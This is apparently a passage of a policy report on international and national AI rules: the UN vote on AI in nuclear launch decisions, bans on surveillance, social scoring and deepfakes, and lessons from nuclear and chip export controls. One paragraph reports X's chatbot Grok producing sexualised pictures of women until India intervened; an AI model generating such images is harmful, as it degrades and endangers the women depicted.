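The United States, the United Kingdom, France and Russia asked for recorded votes, according to *Draft Resolutions, Voting Results, and Explanations of Vote from First Committee 2025*, a collection by the disarmament group Reaching Critical Will. The Assembly adopted the resolution on 1 December 2025 by 118 votes to 9, with 44 abstentions.

The committee vote on 31 October was almost the same, at 115 to 8, again with 44 abstentions. The UN General Assembly (2025) lists how each country voted, and sorting the countries into three groups shows a clear pattern.

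| Group | For | Against | Abstaining |
|---|---|---|---|
| The nine nuclear-armed states | 0 | 6 | 3 |
| Non-nuclear NATO members, Japan, South Korea and Australia | 1 | 0 | 31 |
| Everyone else who voted | 114 | 2 | 10 |

Of the nuclear-armed states, China, India and Pakistan abstained. Among the countries that rely on American nuclear weapons for protection, only Australia voted in favour. All 29 non-nuclear members of NATO abstained, including Türkiye.

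Very few other developing countries abstained or voted against. In Africa, Latin America, the Pacific and South and East Asia, the only non-nuclear ones to abstain were Bhutan, Fiji, the Marshall Islands and Mongolia. Argentina and Burundi voted against, and the Central African Republic joined them in December. Argentina's vote probably had little to do with AI. On the same day, it was the only country to join Israel and the United States in opposing a nuclear-weapon-free zone in the Middle East, according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Adopts More Than 60 Resolutions, Decisions of Its First Committee* (2025).

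The opponents did not defend letting machines launch nuclear weapons. In France's *Explanation of vote* (2025), also delivered on behalf of the United Kingdom and the United States, the three governments complained that the text gave too little credit to AI's possible benefits, and restated their commitment to human control. The United States also objected more broadly to UN rules on the subject. The Arms Control Association reported that Washington had attacked a companion resolution on military AI as a step towards "centralized control over a critical technology".

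Russia thought the initiative premature because states had not agreed on what "artificial intelligence" or "human control" means. It also argued that such talks belong primarily among states with nuclear weapons, according to another automatic transcript, the United Nations' *First Committee, 21st plenary meeting* (2025). The Swiss comment shows that definitions are a real difficulty. But keeping the talks among nuclear-armed states would exclude nearly every developing country, even though a nuclear launch could kill their citizens too.

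America's allies were less hostile. Japan said it abstained because the text needed a better balance between risks and opportunities. But Belgium, Canada and Japan voted for the separate paragraph that put the subject on the Assembly's 2026 agenda.

### What the vote shows about use bans

On its face, the result supports the idea that governments favour bans other countries have to obey. More than a hundred countries in Africa, Asia, Latin America, the Caribbean and the Pacific voted yes in committee, and nobody offered them computing power or technology in return. Mexico had told delegates that the resolution would cost nothing and create no new mechanism.

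Iran and Saudi Arabia, for example, both abstained in that December's vote on autonomous weapons but had supported the nuclear text in committee. Both may want weapons that pick their own targets, but neither has a nuclear arsenal to keep under human control.

The difficulty is that many developing countries vote for almost any resolution that restrains nuclear weapons. Reaching Critical Will has collected General Assembly vote totals that allow a comparison.

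| Subject of the 2025 resolution | For | Against | Abstaining |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI in nuclear command | 118 | 9 | 44 |
| The treaty that bans nuclear weapons | 119 | 45 | 12 |
| Reducing nuclear danger | 117 | 50 | 11 |
| A convention against using nuclear weapons | 116 | 50 | 11 |
| AI in the military domain | 167 | 5 | 5 |

Nearly the same number of governments voted for each of the four nuclear resolutions, so the AI vote is probably better evidence of what they think about nuclear weapons than of what they think about AI. But dozens of governments that usually vote against nuclear disarmament texts seem to have abstained on the AI resolution, which suggests that the rule on AI is easier to accept than disarmament. None of the nine nuclear-armed states voted for the AI resolution.

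The vote also does not show how much supporters care. Voting for a non-binding text about other countries' weapons shows only that a government does not object to it. The result would be stronger evidence of support if those governments had given up something for it, such as trade or aid from a nuclear power, but there is no sign that they had to.

The nine nuclear-armed states would also give up less than it first appears. The resolution cites public affirmations of human control by four of them, and India affirmed it when explaining its vote. Keeping that promise would mostly mean giving up the option of handing launch decisions to AI later. A government might want that option if it feared a surprise attack could kill its leaders before they ordered retaliation.

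### India and Pakistan

India and Pakistan are the most revealing cases, because they are developing countries that would have to obey the rule. Both abstained.

India told the committee that humans would make any decision to use nuclear weapons. But it abstained because it considered AI in nuclear command a complex subject on which governments do not share an understanding of the basic concepts. It added that AI might improve command systems, and that nobody should stigmatise a technology as a whole. India made much the same case against new rules on autonomous weapons. Nobody in either debate proposed restricting India's civilian AI, so the worry about stigma seems to come from having something to protect rather than from being poor.

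Pakistan was slightly more sympathetic to Mexico's text. It voted for the paragraph on malfunctions, intrusion and misleading outputs, on which India abstained. But it abstained on returning to the subject in 2026 and on the resolution as a whole. Pakistan has long campaigned for a ban on autonomous weapons, but it may have been more cautious here because it already has a nuclear arsenal and regards it as its defence against India. Explaining its votes on other nuclear resolutions that week, it objected to humanitarian arguments that sidestep the "legitimate security concerns" of states relying on nuclear deterrence.

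The two countries are so close that a missile fired by one could reach the other within minutes, which gives both of them reasons to want AI in their warning systems and reasons to fear it. Faster analysis could give leaders more time to think, but a convincing false alarm would leave them very little time to discover the mistake. A rule that covered only the final launch decision would not address that danger, though it would stop a government from removing the human from that decision to save time.

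The request to publish policies is addressed to "nuclear-weapon States", which the Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons defines as only the five countries that tested a nuclear device before 1967 (the United States, Russia, the United Kingdom, France and China). India calls itself a responsible nuclear-weapon state and says that this status is not for others to grant. Pakistan calls the treaty discriminatory. Either could argue that the request does not apply to it, although the broader demand for human control is not limited in this way.

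*The UNGA Blueprint on AI in NC3* (2026), a commentary from the Observer Research Foundation, an Indian think tank, treats the resolution as a cautious step towards lower risk, limited by rivalry, uneven commitments and the divide between states with and without nuclear weapons.

### Trust without inspection

A developing country such as Kenya or Peru cannot check whether a nuclear power keeps its word about AI in launch decisions. The software runs inside some of the most secret systems any state operates, and an inspector who could examine it might also learn how to disable it. Mexico's text accepts this limit and requests only voluntary information, "without prejudice to national security".

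States enforce most rules of war by investigating violations afterwards, but this is little help with rules on AI in nuclear launch decisions. After a launch, there might be no court left to punish anyone, and a rule enforced only afterwards would not have protected the victims.

A better argument for promising to keep humans in control of nuclear launches is that leaders rarely want to lose control of their most dangerous weapons, so keeping the promise mostly suits them anyway. Published doctrines could also give officers and engineers grounds to object if a later government wanted to automate a launch. But leaders' self-interest in keeping the promise is weakest when they expect to have no time, which is also when the promise matters most.

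Supporters also need a forum that includes all nine nuclear-armed states. Zimbabwe wanted nuclear-weapon states to be accountable to the review conferences of the Non-Proliferation Treaty, under which most countries gave up nuclear weapons in return for peaceful nuclear technology and a promise of disarmament. The James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *NPT Briefing Book 2026* (2026) reprinted the operative paragraphs of Mexico's resolution ahead of the 2026 review. Even a strong decision there would cover only five of the nine, because India, Pakistan and Israel never joined the treaty and North Korea announced its withdrawal in 2003. The General Assembly includes all nine but cannot compel them. RSIS's *Global Governance of the AI-Nuclear Nexus* (2026), an analysis from Singapore, nevertheless describes the resolution as a key platform for further talks on human control.

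Some supporters of disarmament worry that a rule about who may launch nuclear weapons makes the weapons themselves seem acceptable. Zimbabwe voted yes but insisted that its vote was no licence for "any use or threat of use". New Zealand, which also supported Mexico, similarly criticised a Japanese resolution for condemning "irresponsible nuclear rhetoric", saying the phrase implied that a responsible kind exists. Mexico tried to prevent that reading of its own text by including the words "pending the total elimination of nuclear weapons" four times and stating in the preamble that reducing nuclear risks is not a substitute for disarmament.

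## Mass surveillance, social scoring and impersonation in international and national rules

The Global Call for AI Red Lines, a campaign launched in 2025, calls on states to prohibit mass surveillance, which means monitoring whole populations instead of particular suspects, and social scoring, which means rating people on their behaviour or character and treating them accordingly. These bans would restrict the governments that adopt them, including those of countries like Kenya or Peru, which would give up nothing under a rule about nuclear launches. Every government has a police force, and many police forces already have cameras that recognise faces. Social scoring is also mainly a tool for governments.

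### UNESCO's Recommendation

The widest agreement on mass surveillance or social scoring is UNESCO's *Recommendation on the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence* (2022). The General Conference of UNESCO, the UN agency for education, science and culture, adopted it in Paris on 23 November 2021. Paragraph 26 ends: "AI systems should not be used for social scoring or mass surveillance purposes."

IPS's *UNESCO Member States Adopt Recommended Ethics for AI* (2021) pointed out that UNESCO's 193 member states at the time included countries known to use AI for such surveillance. China and nearly every developing country were members, but the United States and Israel had left at the end of 2018.

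The UNESCO recommendation is not binding, so a government that ignores paragraph 26 faces no court or penalty. Unlike a convention, which states must follow once they ratify it, a recommendation is a formal statement of standards. The General Conference recommended that members apply this one "on a voluntary basis", through whatever laws or other measures they find necessary.

The wording is also loose, because the paragraph defines neither social scoring nor mass surveillance. If a city had 10,000 cameras that compared every passing face with a list of wanted people and deleted those that didn't match, residents might call that mass surveillance, while the mayor could answer that the police were looking only for criminals. The rest of the paragraph would partly support the mayor, because it allows AI where the method is proportionate to a legitimate aim, respects human rights and is based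 on sound science.

Gabriela Ramos, who spoke for UNESCO on the guidelines, said that such technologies are invasive and infringe on human rights, but did not name any country or company that used them, according to the South China Morning Post's *UN agency pushes global AI ethics norm*. Not naming them probably helped the text win approval, as did its other provisions. The Recommendation also asks the most technologically advanced countries to share the benefits of AI with the least advanced, and acknowledges that low- and middle-income countries have had too small a part in the debate on AI ethics. A government could support the document for these provisions and barely notice one sentence about surveillance, so its approval is weak evidence that it meant to restrain its own police.

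### Article 5 of the EU AI Act

The European Union has gone much further. Article 5 of its AI Act has banned certain AI practices since February 2025, and companies that break it risk fines of up to 35 million euros or 7 percent of their worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

Article 5 doesn't use the phrase "mass surveillance". It bans particular practices instead, which makes the rules easier to enforce. The ones that matter most here are:

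- scoring people on their social behaviour or personal traits, if the score leads to bad treatment in an unrelated setting or treatment out of proportion to what they did
- predicting that someone will commit a crime solely from a profile or an assessment of personality
- building face-recognition databases by collecting images indiscriminately from the internet or security cameras
- inferring emotions at work or in education, except for medical or safety reasons
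- using biometric data, such as a face or a gait, to infer someone's race, politics, religion or sexual orientation
- identifying people in public places in real time for law enforcement, with exceptions

A city would clearly break the ban on scoring if it refused someone public housing for being rude on social media. The ban would still allow a bank to refuse a loan to an applicant who had not repaid their last one, because the score and the decision both concern repaying loans.

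The last item matters most to police, and it has three exceptions. Officers may use live identification to search for missing people and for victims of abduction, trafficking or sexual exploitation. They may use it to prevent a specific and imminent threat to life or a real threat of a terrorist attack. They may also use it to find a suspect in a listed serious crime that carries a maximum sentence of at least four years.

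Even then, police may use the system only to confirm the identity of the person they are looking for. If a child disappeared near a railway station, for example, they would need permission from a judge or an independent authority to search that station's cameras for a limited time. In an emergency they could start at once, but would have to apply within 24 hours and delete the results if permission was refused. They must also assess the effect on fundamental rights beforehand. Police can do none of this until the member state has passed a law allowing it, and a state may choose to keep the ban complete.

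These rules still leave large gaps. The ban covers only live identification, so police may still run face recognition on recorded footage, under lighter rules. The Act exempts military and national security uses. It also governs what companies sell and use in the EU, so a European company can still sell police in Africa or Asia a system that it could not sell at home.

### Laws and bills in developing countries

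Several developing countries have written similar lists. The table compares five of them.

| Country | Text and status | Main forbidden uses | Exemptions for police and security | Limit on ability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brazil | AI bill; passed by the Senate in 2024, before the Chamber of Deputies in October 2026 | Harmful manipulation, crime prediction from profiles, unfair social scoring by the state, autonomous weapons, child abuse material, live biometric identification in public | Four broad exceptions for live identification; national defence is outside the law | None |
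| Vietnam | AI law; passed in December 2025, in force since March 2026 | Deceptive imitation of real people or events, exploiting vulnerable groups, fake content that seriously threatens security or public order | AI used only for defence, security or state cryptography is outside the law | None |
| Kazakhstan | AI law; signed in November 2025, in force since January 2026 | Manipulation, social scoring, reading emotions without consent, live biometric identification in public | Live identification is legal where other laws provide for it | None |
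| Peru | 2025 regulation under the AI law of 2023 | Manipulation, mass surveillance without a legal basis, lethal autonomous systems in civilian life | National defence and national security | None |
| Kenya | Data Protection Act of 2019 | No AI use by name; people may refuse certain decisions made solely by software | Data processing needed for national security or the public interest | None |

The last column is "none" in every row, which fits the common claim. These legislators wrote rules about what AI is used for, so a company in São Paulo or Hanoi could build a model of any size without breaking them.

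The exemptions fit it much less well. Peru's regulation forbids mass surveillance "without a legal basis", so a later law could permit it. Kazakhstan's parliament can widen its exception by amending a statute other than the AI law, perhaps one on policing. Vietnam exempts AI used only for security, where a ban on surveillance would have had the most effect. Kenya's law is older and broader than the others and protects people from some automated decisions, but not from camera surveillance.

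#### Brazil's bill in detail

On paper, Brazil's bill has one of the strictest lists of banned uses. Article 13 of the 2024 committee text, published by the Senado Federal, Brazil's upper house, would ban developing, deploying or using AI for the purposes in the table. Developers would also have to take steps to stop customers from using their systems for those purposes.

The ban on live identification has four exceptions:

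- Police may use it in a criminal investigation if a judge has approved it, there are reasonable signs that the person was involved, no other evidence will do and the offence is not a minor one.
- They may use it to find crime victims and missing people, or where there is a grave and imminent threat to someone's life or safety.
- They may use it when they catch someone committing a crime that carries more than two years in prison, provided they tell a judge immediately.
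- They may use it to recapture fugitives, carry out arrest warrants and enforce restrictions that a court has imposed.

The exception for investigations is narrow, but the one for warrants could undo the rule. A country of more than 200 million people always has outstanding warrants, and police don't know where a fugitive will appear, so finding fugitives this way would mean constantly scanning everyone in every public place. The bill does require any such use to be proportionate and strictly necessary, and a public official must review what the software infers. But it expressly requires a judge's prior approval only for investigations, while the EU requires approval for each use, with a short delay allowed in emergencies.

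The bill also restricts some other practices less than the EU's law does. It classes emotion recognition as high-risk, which makes it legal but subject to extra duties, while the EU bans it at work and in schools. The bill's ban on social scoring applies only to public authorities, and only where the scoring is illegitimate or disproportionate.

The Brazilian bill's ban on autonomous weapons is also weaker than it looks. Article 13 forbids AI in such weapons, but Article 1 exempts systems developed and used exclusively for national defence. The ban would therefore apply to a police drone or a private security company, but not to the army. Brazil has spent years asking other governments for a treaty on autonomous weapons, yet its own bill would do little to restrain its armed forces in the meantime.

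Article 1 also exempts research, development and testing before a system reaches the market, but not tests in real conditions. The bill mentions "systemic risk" from general-purpose AI, but defines it by the harm to people's rights and sets no threshold for computing power. These provisions leave the bill far from a cap on capabilities.

The Chamber of Deputies has been slow to act on the bill. It set up a special committee in April 2025. In June 2026 the Chamber's president, Hugo Motta, ruled out an immediate vote because the rapporteur was still writing a report and the Chamber needed an agreement with the Senate, according to Correio do Povo's *Motta descarta votar regulamentação da IA nesta semana*. By July the vote had been postponed until after the October elections, according to Startupi's *Congresso adia fechamento do Marco Legal e IA habitará no limbo legal* (2026). On 1 October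 the bill was still in the Chamber, with 37 other proposals attached, according to Senado Notícias' *Descartada em encontro de EUA e China, regulação da IA é analisada* (2026).

A separate Brazilian bill on facial recognition would set general rules for public bodies and operators of essential services that identify people by face or other biometric data. The Senado Federal's *Projeto de Lei n° 1828, de 2023* (2026) records that the Chamber sent the bill to the Senate, which registered it on 1 September 2026. Brazil could have a law on how officials may use facial recognition before it has one that bans any such use.

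### What police forces were already doing

Brazil's government approved the UNESCO text in 2021. Brazilian police had been using facial recognition since 2014 without any specific legal framework, according to *Position on PL 2338/2020 and biometric identification systems (facial recognition)*, a statement by the anti-corruption group Transparência Brasil. They continued to use it after the government approved the text.

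The group is as worried about money as about privacy. In the state of Goiás, new companies with no evident expertise won contracts worth millions to install and run the technology. Public bodies usually bought it without competitive bidding, published no assessments of its effects and often did not know whether it worked. Private companies then held images of the faces of people the cameras recorded.

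State politicians in Brazil have mostly wanted more surveillance. A Brazilian group that campaigns for racial justice examined 183 AI proposals from 2023 to 2025 in five state assemblies, including those of Rio de Janeiro and São Paulo. Bocchini (2026) reported in *Proposições legislativas sobre IA favorecem controle e vigilância* that the proposals dealt far more with control and surveillance than with subjects such as education. At the national level, one current bill would use AI to monitor men who have attacked women, a kind of surveillance that many voters would welcome.

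Brazil is not alone. In March 2020 India's home minister, Amit Shah, told parliament that software had identified more than 1,100 people from footage of that February's riots in Delhi, using photographs from driving licences and voter records. India supported the UNESCO text the following year. Police in Nairobi have used a camera network built by the Chinese company Huawei since the mid-2010s.

These governments did not necessarily all break their word. Searching riot footage for suspects is arguably ordinary detective work, and a camera network is mass surveillance only if the police use it to track the general public. But the Delhi search included the photographs of millions of licence holders who had nothing to do with the riots. The difficulty with a vague norm is that each government can approve the ban and sincerely believe that its own system falls outside it.

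### The case for a full ban and the case for exemptions

Direitos na Rede (2025), a Brazilian coalition of digital rights groups, asked for a ban on facial recognition in public security "without any exception". It argued that each false match violates someone's rights to be presumed innocent and to move freely, and that the harm falls most heavily on Black Brazilians, whom the police have long treated as suspects.

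Even accurate software produces mostly false matches when very few of the people it scans are wanted. Suppose that 100,000 people pass through a station in a day, that five of them are wanted, and that the software wrongly flags one innocent person in a thousand. If it catches all five, it still flags about 100 innocent people, so roughly 95 percent of its alerts are wrong. An officer can check each alert before making an arrest, but about 100 innocent people a day would have to prove who they are.

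Another objection is that the exceptions weaken the rule too much. O Jacaré's *Estudo aponta riscos de tecnologias de reconhecimento facial* (2025) reports that Brazil's federal public defenders and CESeC, a research centre on policing, concluded that the Senate's text has so many exceptions that it works in practice as a broad authorisation. A network that police may switch on only for emergencies still has to be in place all year. Once a city has paid for the cameras and software, using them for other purposes costs little, and people on the street can't tell what the system is doing.

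Supporters of police use reply that public security is a constitutional duty of the Brazilian state and that police have always identified people by physical traits such as fingerprints, which are also biometric data. Brazil's Federal Police is now installing a system that handles both fingerprints and faces. Supporters argue that a full ban would forbid officers to look for a kidnapped child with a tool that any shopping centre could buy, and that supervision is the sensible response to abuse. Poorer countries have an extra reason to find this argument attractive, because a state with few officers and high violent crime gains more from cameras than a rich state that can afford patrols.

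The missing child is a good argument for a narrow exception, because a judge can approve a search for one face, in one district, for one day, and can check afterwards that it stopped. Scanning crowds for anyone with an outstanding warrant has no such end point, so the example is poor support for it. The EU's procedure shows that a legislature can write the narrow version, but it needs available, independent judges and regulators with enough staff to inspect police systems. Where a country lacks them, the campaigners' case for a simple ban is stronger, since a judge can more easily see that officers have broken a complete ban than that they have stretched an exception.

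No country in the table has chosen a complete ban. *AI governance through global red lines can help prevent unacceptable risks* describes a stricter idea, which none of them has adopted either. It would turn the use ban into a behaviour ban, so an AI agent would have to refuse to monitor a public street even if its owner wanted it for home security. Interior ministries have shown no interest in this, probably because it would take the decision away from the police as well as the owner.

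### Three ways to regulate impersonation

Governments have been much keener to act against AI that imitates people. They do not need it for policing, and it can harm almost anyone. A pensioner may get a call from a cloned voice that sounds like a grandson in trouble. Officials are targets too. Before Brazil's 2024 municipal elections, federal police investigated a fabricated recording in which the mayor of Manaus seemed to insult teachers.

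Women and girls suffer most from deepfakes, which are realistic fake images, video or audio, usually of real people. Baerbock, the General Assembly president, told the Geneva dialogue that a reported 99 percent of deepfakes are sexual and 96 percent target women and girls, according to the United Nations' *From AI to ‘killer robots’*. A minister who wants to act against deepfakes will not have to overrule the police.

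Three different rules often go by the same name.

A disclosure rule requires a company to tell people when they are talking to a machine. A bank's chatbot, for example, would have to identify itself as a chatbot. Honest companies will comply with the rule, but fraudsters will ignore it.

A labelling rule applies to content. It requires the maker of an image generator to mark each picture, either visibly or in a form only software can read, or requires a social network to show a notice beside the post. Labels help readers who wonder whether a speech really happened, but they don't help a woman whose classmates are passing around a fake nude picture of her, because everyone may already know it is fake. Cropping or re-recording a file can also remove its label.

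A ban on deepfakes of real people forbids them even when they are labelled. It is the only one of the three rules that would help her, but it is also the most dangerous for free speech, because political satire has long imitated real people.

The EU now uses all three. Its disclosure and labelling duties generally apply from 2 August 2026, according to *EU AI Act Amendments Enter into Force*, a note by the law firm Steptoe. Makers of generators that were already on the market had until 2 December 2026 to add machine-readable marks. Two new prohibitions in Article 5 began to apply that same day, according to *Digital Omnibus Regulation on AI*, a summary by the law firm Abreu Advogados. They cover AI systems that make sexual images of real people without their consent and systems that make child sexual abuse material.

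The new bans were a response to "nudification" apps, which alter photographs to make people look naked. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026) explains that a company may not sell a system intended for making such images. It also may not sell a general image generator that foreseeably and repeatedly produces them, unless it has taken reasonable measures to prevent this, such as training the model to refuse, filtering its output and responding to reports of misuse. Users break the law only if they make the images on purpose.

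The prohibition is partly a use ban and partly a behaviour ban, since developers have to design the system to refuse. It is not a capability cap. Although legislators were plainly angry about a particular harm, they stated in the preamble that the prohibition should not stop companies from developing the technical ability to generate or alter images.

In Geneva, Guterres also proposed a child safety pledge. No company would let its AI generate sexual images of children, and every company would have to detect, report and remove them. Companies would also have to test any system that children can use for risks specific to children. The companies doing this work would mostly be foreign, so the pledge is one of the easiest behaviour bans for a developing country to support.

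Brazil's AI bill would give people a right to know when they are dealing with AI, except where the system serves only cybersecurity or cyberdefence. It would also require AI-generated content to carry an identifier that lets others check where it came from, though artists could put the notice in the credits to avoid spoiling the work. The bill would ban AI that enables child abuse material but has no general ban on deepfakes of adults. In April 2025, Congress separately raised the penalty for psychological violence against women by half if the offender uses AI to alter the victim's image or voice.

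### Enforcement and critics in India and Brazil

India acted quickly, mainly through rules for online platforms. Since 20 February 2026, services that let people create or share realistic synthetic audio, images or video have had to label it clearly and embed a lasting marker where they can. Large social networks must also ask users whether a post is synthetic and check the answer by technical means. The government also cut the time platforms have to obey an official removal order from 36 hours to three.

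There is evidence that India's pressure works. In January, before the new rules took effect, the IT ministry ordered the social network X to stop its chatbot, Grok, from producing sexualised pictures of women. According to Indian officials, X admitted lapses, blocked about 3,500 items and deleted more than 600 accounts. Baerbock later praised this episode in Geneva. As a large market, India got a foreign company to change its product within days without a global treaty, but a country of two million people might have had to wait much longer for a reply.

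The authorities have also acted against political opponents. In September 2025 the Bihar branch of the opposition Congress party posted an AI video in which Prime Minister Narendra Modi's late mother appeared in a dream and scolded him over politics. Delhi police opened a case after a complaint from a member of Modi's party, and the Patna High Court ordered the video's removal. The court's decision had some justification, since Modi's mother was dead and had not been a politician. But the video also criticized the country's most powerful person a few weeks before a state election, and few viewers can have thought the dream scene was real footage.

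The new three-hour limit makes such cases harder to judge well, because a platform has only that long after receiving an order to decide whether a video is fraud, satire or something in between. Most companies will delete a video that might be a joke, because they lose almost nothing by deleting a joke, but if they keep a video that turns out to be unlawful, they may lose their legal protection against liability for what users post.

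Brazil's strictest AI rules apply to elections. In February 2024 the Superior Electoral Court, which both runs elections and judges disputes about them, banned deepfakes from campaigns and required labels on other AI-made material. A candidate who breaks the ban can lose the right to run or, if elected, lose office. Startupi noted that the court imposed immediate and severe requirements for the 2026 elections while the general AI bill stalled in Congress.

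The electoral ban covers deepfakes that help a candidate as well as those that do harm, even if the person shown consented. It prohibits a crude fake of a rival taking a bribe, as most voters would surely want. Read literally, it also prohibits a comic video in which a dead president rises from the grave to mock a governor seeking re-election. Judges can tell the two apart if they have time, but they rarely have it in the last week of a campaign.

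The risk that governments will use such bans against their critics is greater where courts are weaker. Vietnam's law forbids fake content that seriously threatens national security or public order, and Vietnam already imprisons bloggers for broadly worded security offences. China requires generative AI providers to show that their models will not produce forbidden content on sensitive topics, as the OECD.AI article notes. Legally, this is a behaviour ban much like the European duty to stop a model from undressing people, but it protects the government from its citizens rather than women from strangers.

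Rules against impersonation are popular for two reasons that are hard to separate. Governments share their citizens' interest in stopping fraud and sexual abuse, and some also gain a new way to remove criticism. A rule's wording gives some indication of which reason matters more. The EU's ban on sexual deepfakes covers only realistic depictions of identifiable people's intimate parts or sexual activity, and expressly excludes cartoonish or physically impossible ones. An official could do very little with this ban against a satirist, but far more with a ban on fake content that threatens "public order".

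## How limits on nuclear technology and AI chips shaped attitudes to capability caps

Governments have never agreed on an international cap on AI capabilities, so there is no record of developing countries voting on one. But developing countries have long experience of limits on other powerful technologies. Their diplomats complained of technology denial over reactors, rockets and supercomputers decades before the same complaint arose over AI chips.

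### The bargain in the Non-Proliferation Treaty

The nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 let five countries keep a weapon that it forbade to every other member. The full text, in UNODA's *Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT)* (UNODA is the UN's disarmament office), sets out what each side promised:

- Under Article II, countries without nuclear weapons promise not to make, acquire or receive them.
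- Article IV recognises the "inalienable right" of all members to develop nuclear energy for peaceful purposes. Members must also help with "the fullest possible exchange" of equipment, materials and information, with the needs of developing areas in mind.
- Under Article VI, every member promises to negotiate in good faith on ending the nuclear arms race and on disarmament.

The first promise is much easier to enforce than the other two. Article III requires countries without nuclear weapons to accept inspections of all their nuclear material by the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). The nuclear powers have no such duty, and Article VI sets no deadline for disarmament. Nigeria would break the treaty immediately if it built a bomb, but the United States and Russia can keep thousands of warheads for decades and say they are still negotiating.

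The treaty's dividing line between nuclear powers and other members, a nuclear test before 1967, is also permanent, because any amendment needs the consent of all five nuclear powers. Other members had some leverage at first because the treaty's future had to be decided after 25 years. In May 1995 they agreed to extend it indefinitely, so the nuclear powers no longer needed anyone's vote to keep it in force.

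India refused to join a treaty on these terms. The Indian politician Jaswant Singh's 1998 essay *Against Nuclear Apartheid*, published a few months after India tested nuclear weapons, gave the objection its best-known name. But around 190 countries did join. Most had no weapons programme to give up, and they gained some assurance that their neighbours would not start one. An unfair treaty can evidently attract nearly every government if most of them never wanted what it bans.

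### How supplier controls produced the complaint

The phrase "technology denial" comes more from events outside the treaty. In 1974 India exploded a nuclear device using plutonium from a research reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful purposes. The main exporting countries responded by forming the Nuclear Suppliers Group, which published common rules for nuclear exports in 1978. In 1992 its members agreed to sell reactors and fuel only to countries that opened all their nuclear facilities to inspection. They also began to control exports of dual-use goods, such as precision machine tools, which have both nuclear and ordinary industrial uses.

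Few developing countries helped write these rules. Brazil, Mexico and South Africa later joined the Nuclear Suppliers Group, which now has 48 members, but most poor countries only buy from them.

India repeatedly ran into such controls. The United States stopped supplying fuel to a power station it had built at Tarapur, near Mumbai, after a 1978 American law required wider inspections. In the 1980s the United States refused to sell India the supercomputer it wanted, partly for fear that weapons designers would use it, and approved a weaker one for weather forecasting. In the early 1990s the United States pressured Russia into cancelling the transfer of rocket-engine technology to India's space agency.

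The restrictions delayed India by years but did not stop it for good. It had its own supercomputer by 1991 and flew a rocket with its own cryogenic engine in 2014. The delays affected weather forecasts and satellites as well as weapons, so an Indian official who is told that a limit on computing power is only about safety has reason to doubt it.

The Non-Aligned Movement, a group of about 120 mostly developing countries, has a standing position based on such experiences. It objects to "undue restrictions" on exports for peaceful purposes, and wants controls to come from universal, non-discriminatory agreements that all countries negotiate. Because its objection is to controls set by closed groups of supplier countries, a universal cap on AI that every country helped to write could in principle meet its conditions.

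Suppliers have a serious reason to restrict nuclear technology. The centrifuges that enrich uranium to about 4 percent for a power station can also enrich it to 90 percent for a bomb, so a seller cannot easily supply one ability without the other. Iran Daily, a state-run newspaper, complains that countries without nuclear weapons have met suspicion when they pursued peaceful nuclear technology. But Iran gave other countries good reason for suspicion by hiding an enrichment plant from inspectors until opponents of its government exposed it in 2002.

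Most developing countries do not reject non-proliferation itself. In 2024 the United Nations General Assembly's disarmament committee voted 166 to 3, with 8 abstentions, for a resolution on complying with arms control and non-proliferation agreements, according to a UN press release. Iran, North Korea and Syria voted against it.

Suppliers also weakened their case by making an exception for India. In 2008 the Nuclear Suppliers Group, under American pressure, allowed civilian nuclear trade with India even though it had never joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty. Countries such as Egypt and Indonesia could fairly question what they had gained by keeping their promise not to build a bomb.

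### Why almost every country joined the Montreal Protocol

The Montreal Protocol of 1987, which phased out chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, also restricted a useful technology. Refrigerators and air conditioners used these chemicals, and demand was growing fastest in poor, hot countries. Yet every UN member had ratified the protocol by 2009, and developing countries rarely describe it as a denial of technology.

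The Montreal Protocol on ozone-depleting chemicals set the same final goal for every country but different deadlines. Developing countries that used less than 0.3 kilograms of the chemicals per person a year could delay their obligations by ten years. Rich countries largely stopped using CFCs by 1996, while developing countries had until 2010. When governments extended the treaty in 2016 to HFCs, a group of chemicals that warm the climate, they gave India, Pakistan and several Gulf states an even later start than China and Brazil.

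In 1990, rich countries also agreed to pay the extra costs of compliance, such as the cost of converting a refrigerator factory to a different coolant, through a new Multilateral Fund. The fund has since spent billions of dollars. Its executive committee has seven members from developing countries and seven from developed ones, and a contested decision needs a majority in each group.

It also helped that members had to stop trading in the chemicals with countries that stayed outside, which made refusing to join expensive. A few companies made most of the chemicals and could sell substitutes. Above all, the rich countries had caused most of the damage and acted first.

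Nobody can say how much each feature mattered, but the order of events suggests that money was important. The original 1987 text included the trade penalties, but China and India joined only in 1991 and 1992, after rich countries had agreed to the Fund. For many smaller countries, the extra ten years and a supply of affordable substitutes may have been enough.

The comparison with AI is imperfect because a factory owner can switch coolants, but a laboratory that wants a more capable model has no substitute for one. The lack of a substitute matters less to users who need only models below the cap.

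### The American tiers for AI chips

The United States began restricting exports of advanced AI chips to China in October 2022. A year later it also began requiring licences to export them to more than 40 other countries, including Egypt, Kazakhstan, Pakistan, Saudi Arabia, the United Arab Emirates and Vietnam. One purpose was to prevent buyers there from passing chips on to China.

In January 2025, a week before President Biden left office, the Commerce Department published a rule that sorted the world's countries into three tiers.

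| Tier | Examples | Access to advanced American chips |
|---|---|---|
| The United States and 18 partners | Japan, the United Kingdom, Taiwan | No national ceiling |
| Most other countries | India, Brazil, Kenya, Indonesia, Poland, Switzerland | About 50,000 chips per country up to 2027, with exceptions |
| Countries under an American arms embargo, and Macau | China, Russia, Iran, the Democratic Republic of Congo, Haiti, Zimbabwe | Almost none |

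The ceiling was measured in units of the H100, a leading chip from the American company Nvidia. It had large exceptions. A university or hospital could buy up to about 1,700 chips a year without reducing its country's allowance. A company that passed a security review could exceed the ceiling, up to about 320,000 chips in one country by the end of 2027. Governments could double their allowance by aligning their export controls with Washington's.

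American cloud companies could also apply for a general permit to build data centres abroad. Permit holders could put no more than 7 percent of their AI computing power in any one middle-tier country and had to keep at least half of it in the United States. The rule would also require a licence to export a model's weights, the learned numbers that make up the model, if the developer had kept them private and had used more than 10^26 calculations in training.

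None of the 18 partners was a developing country. The rule ranked countries by how much the US government trusted them, not simply by wealth, and it put Switzerland and Poland in the same tier as Kenya. American companies could still train models of any size at home, and so could a Kenyan company if it could get the chips.

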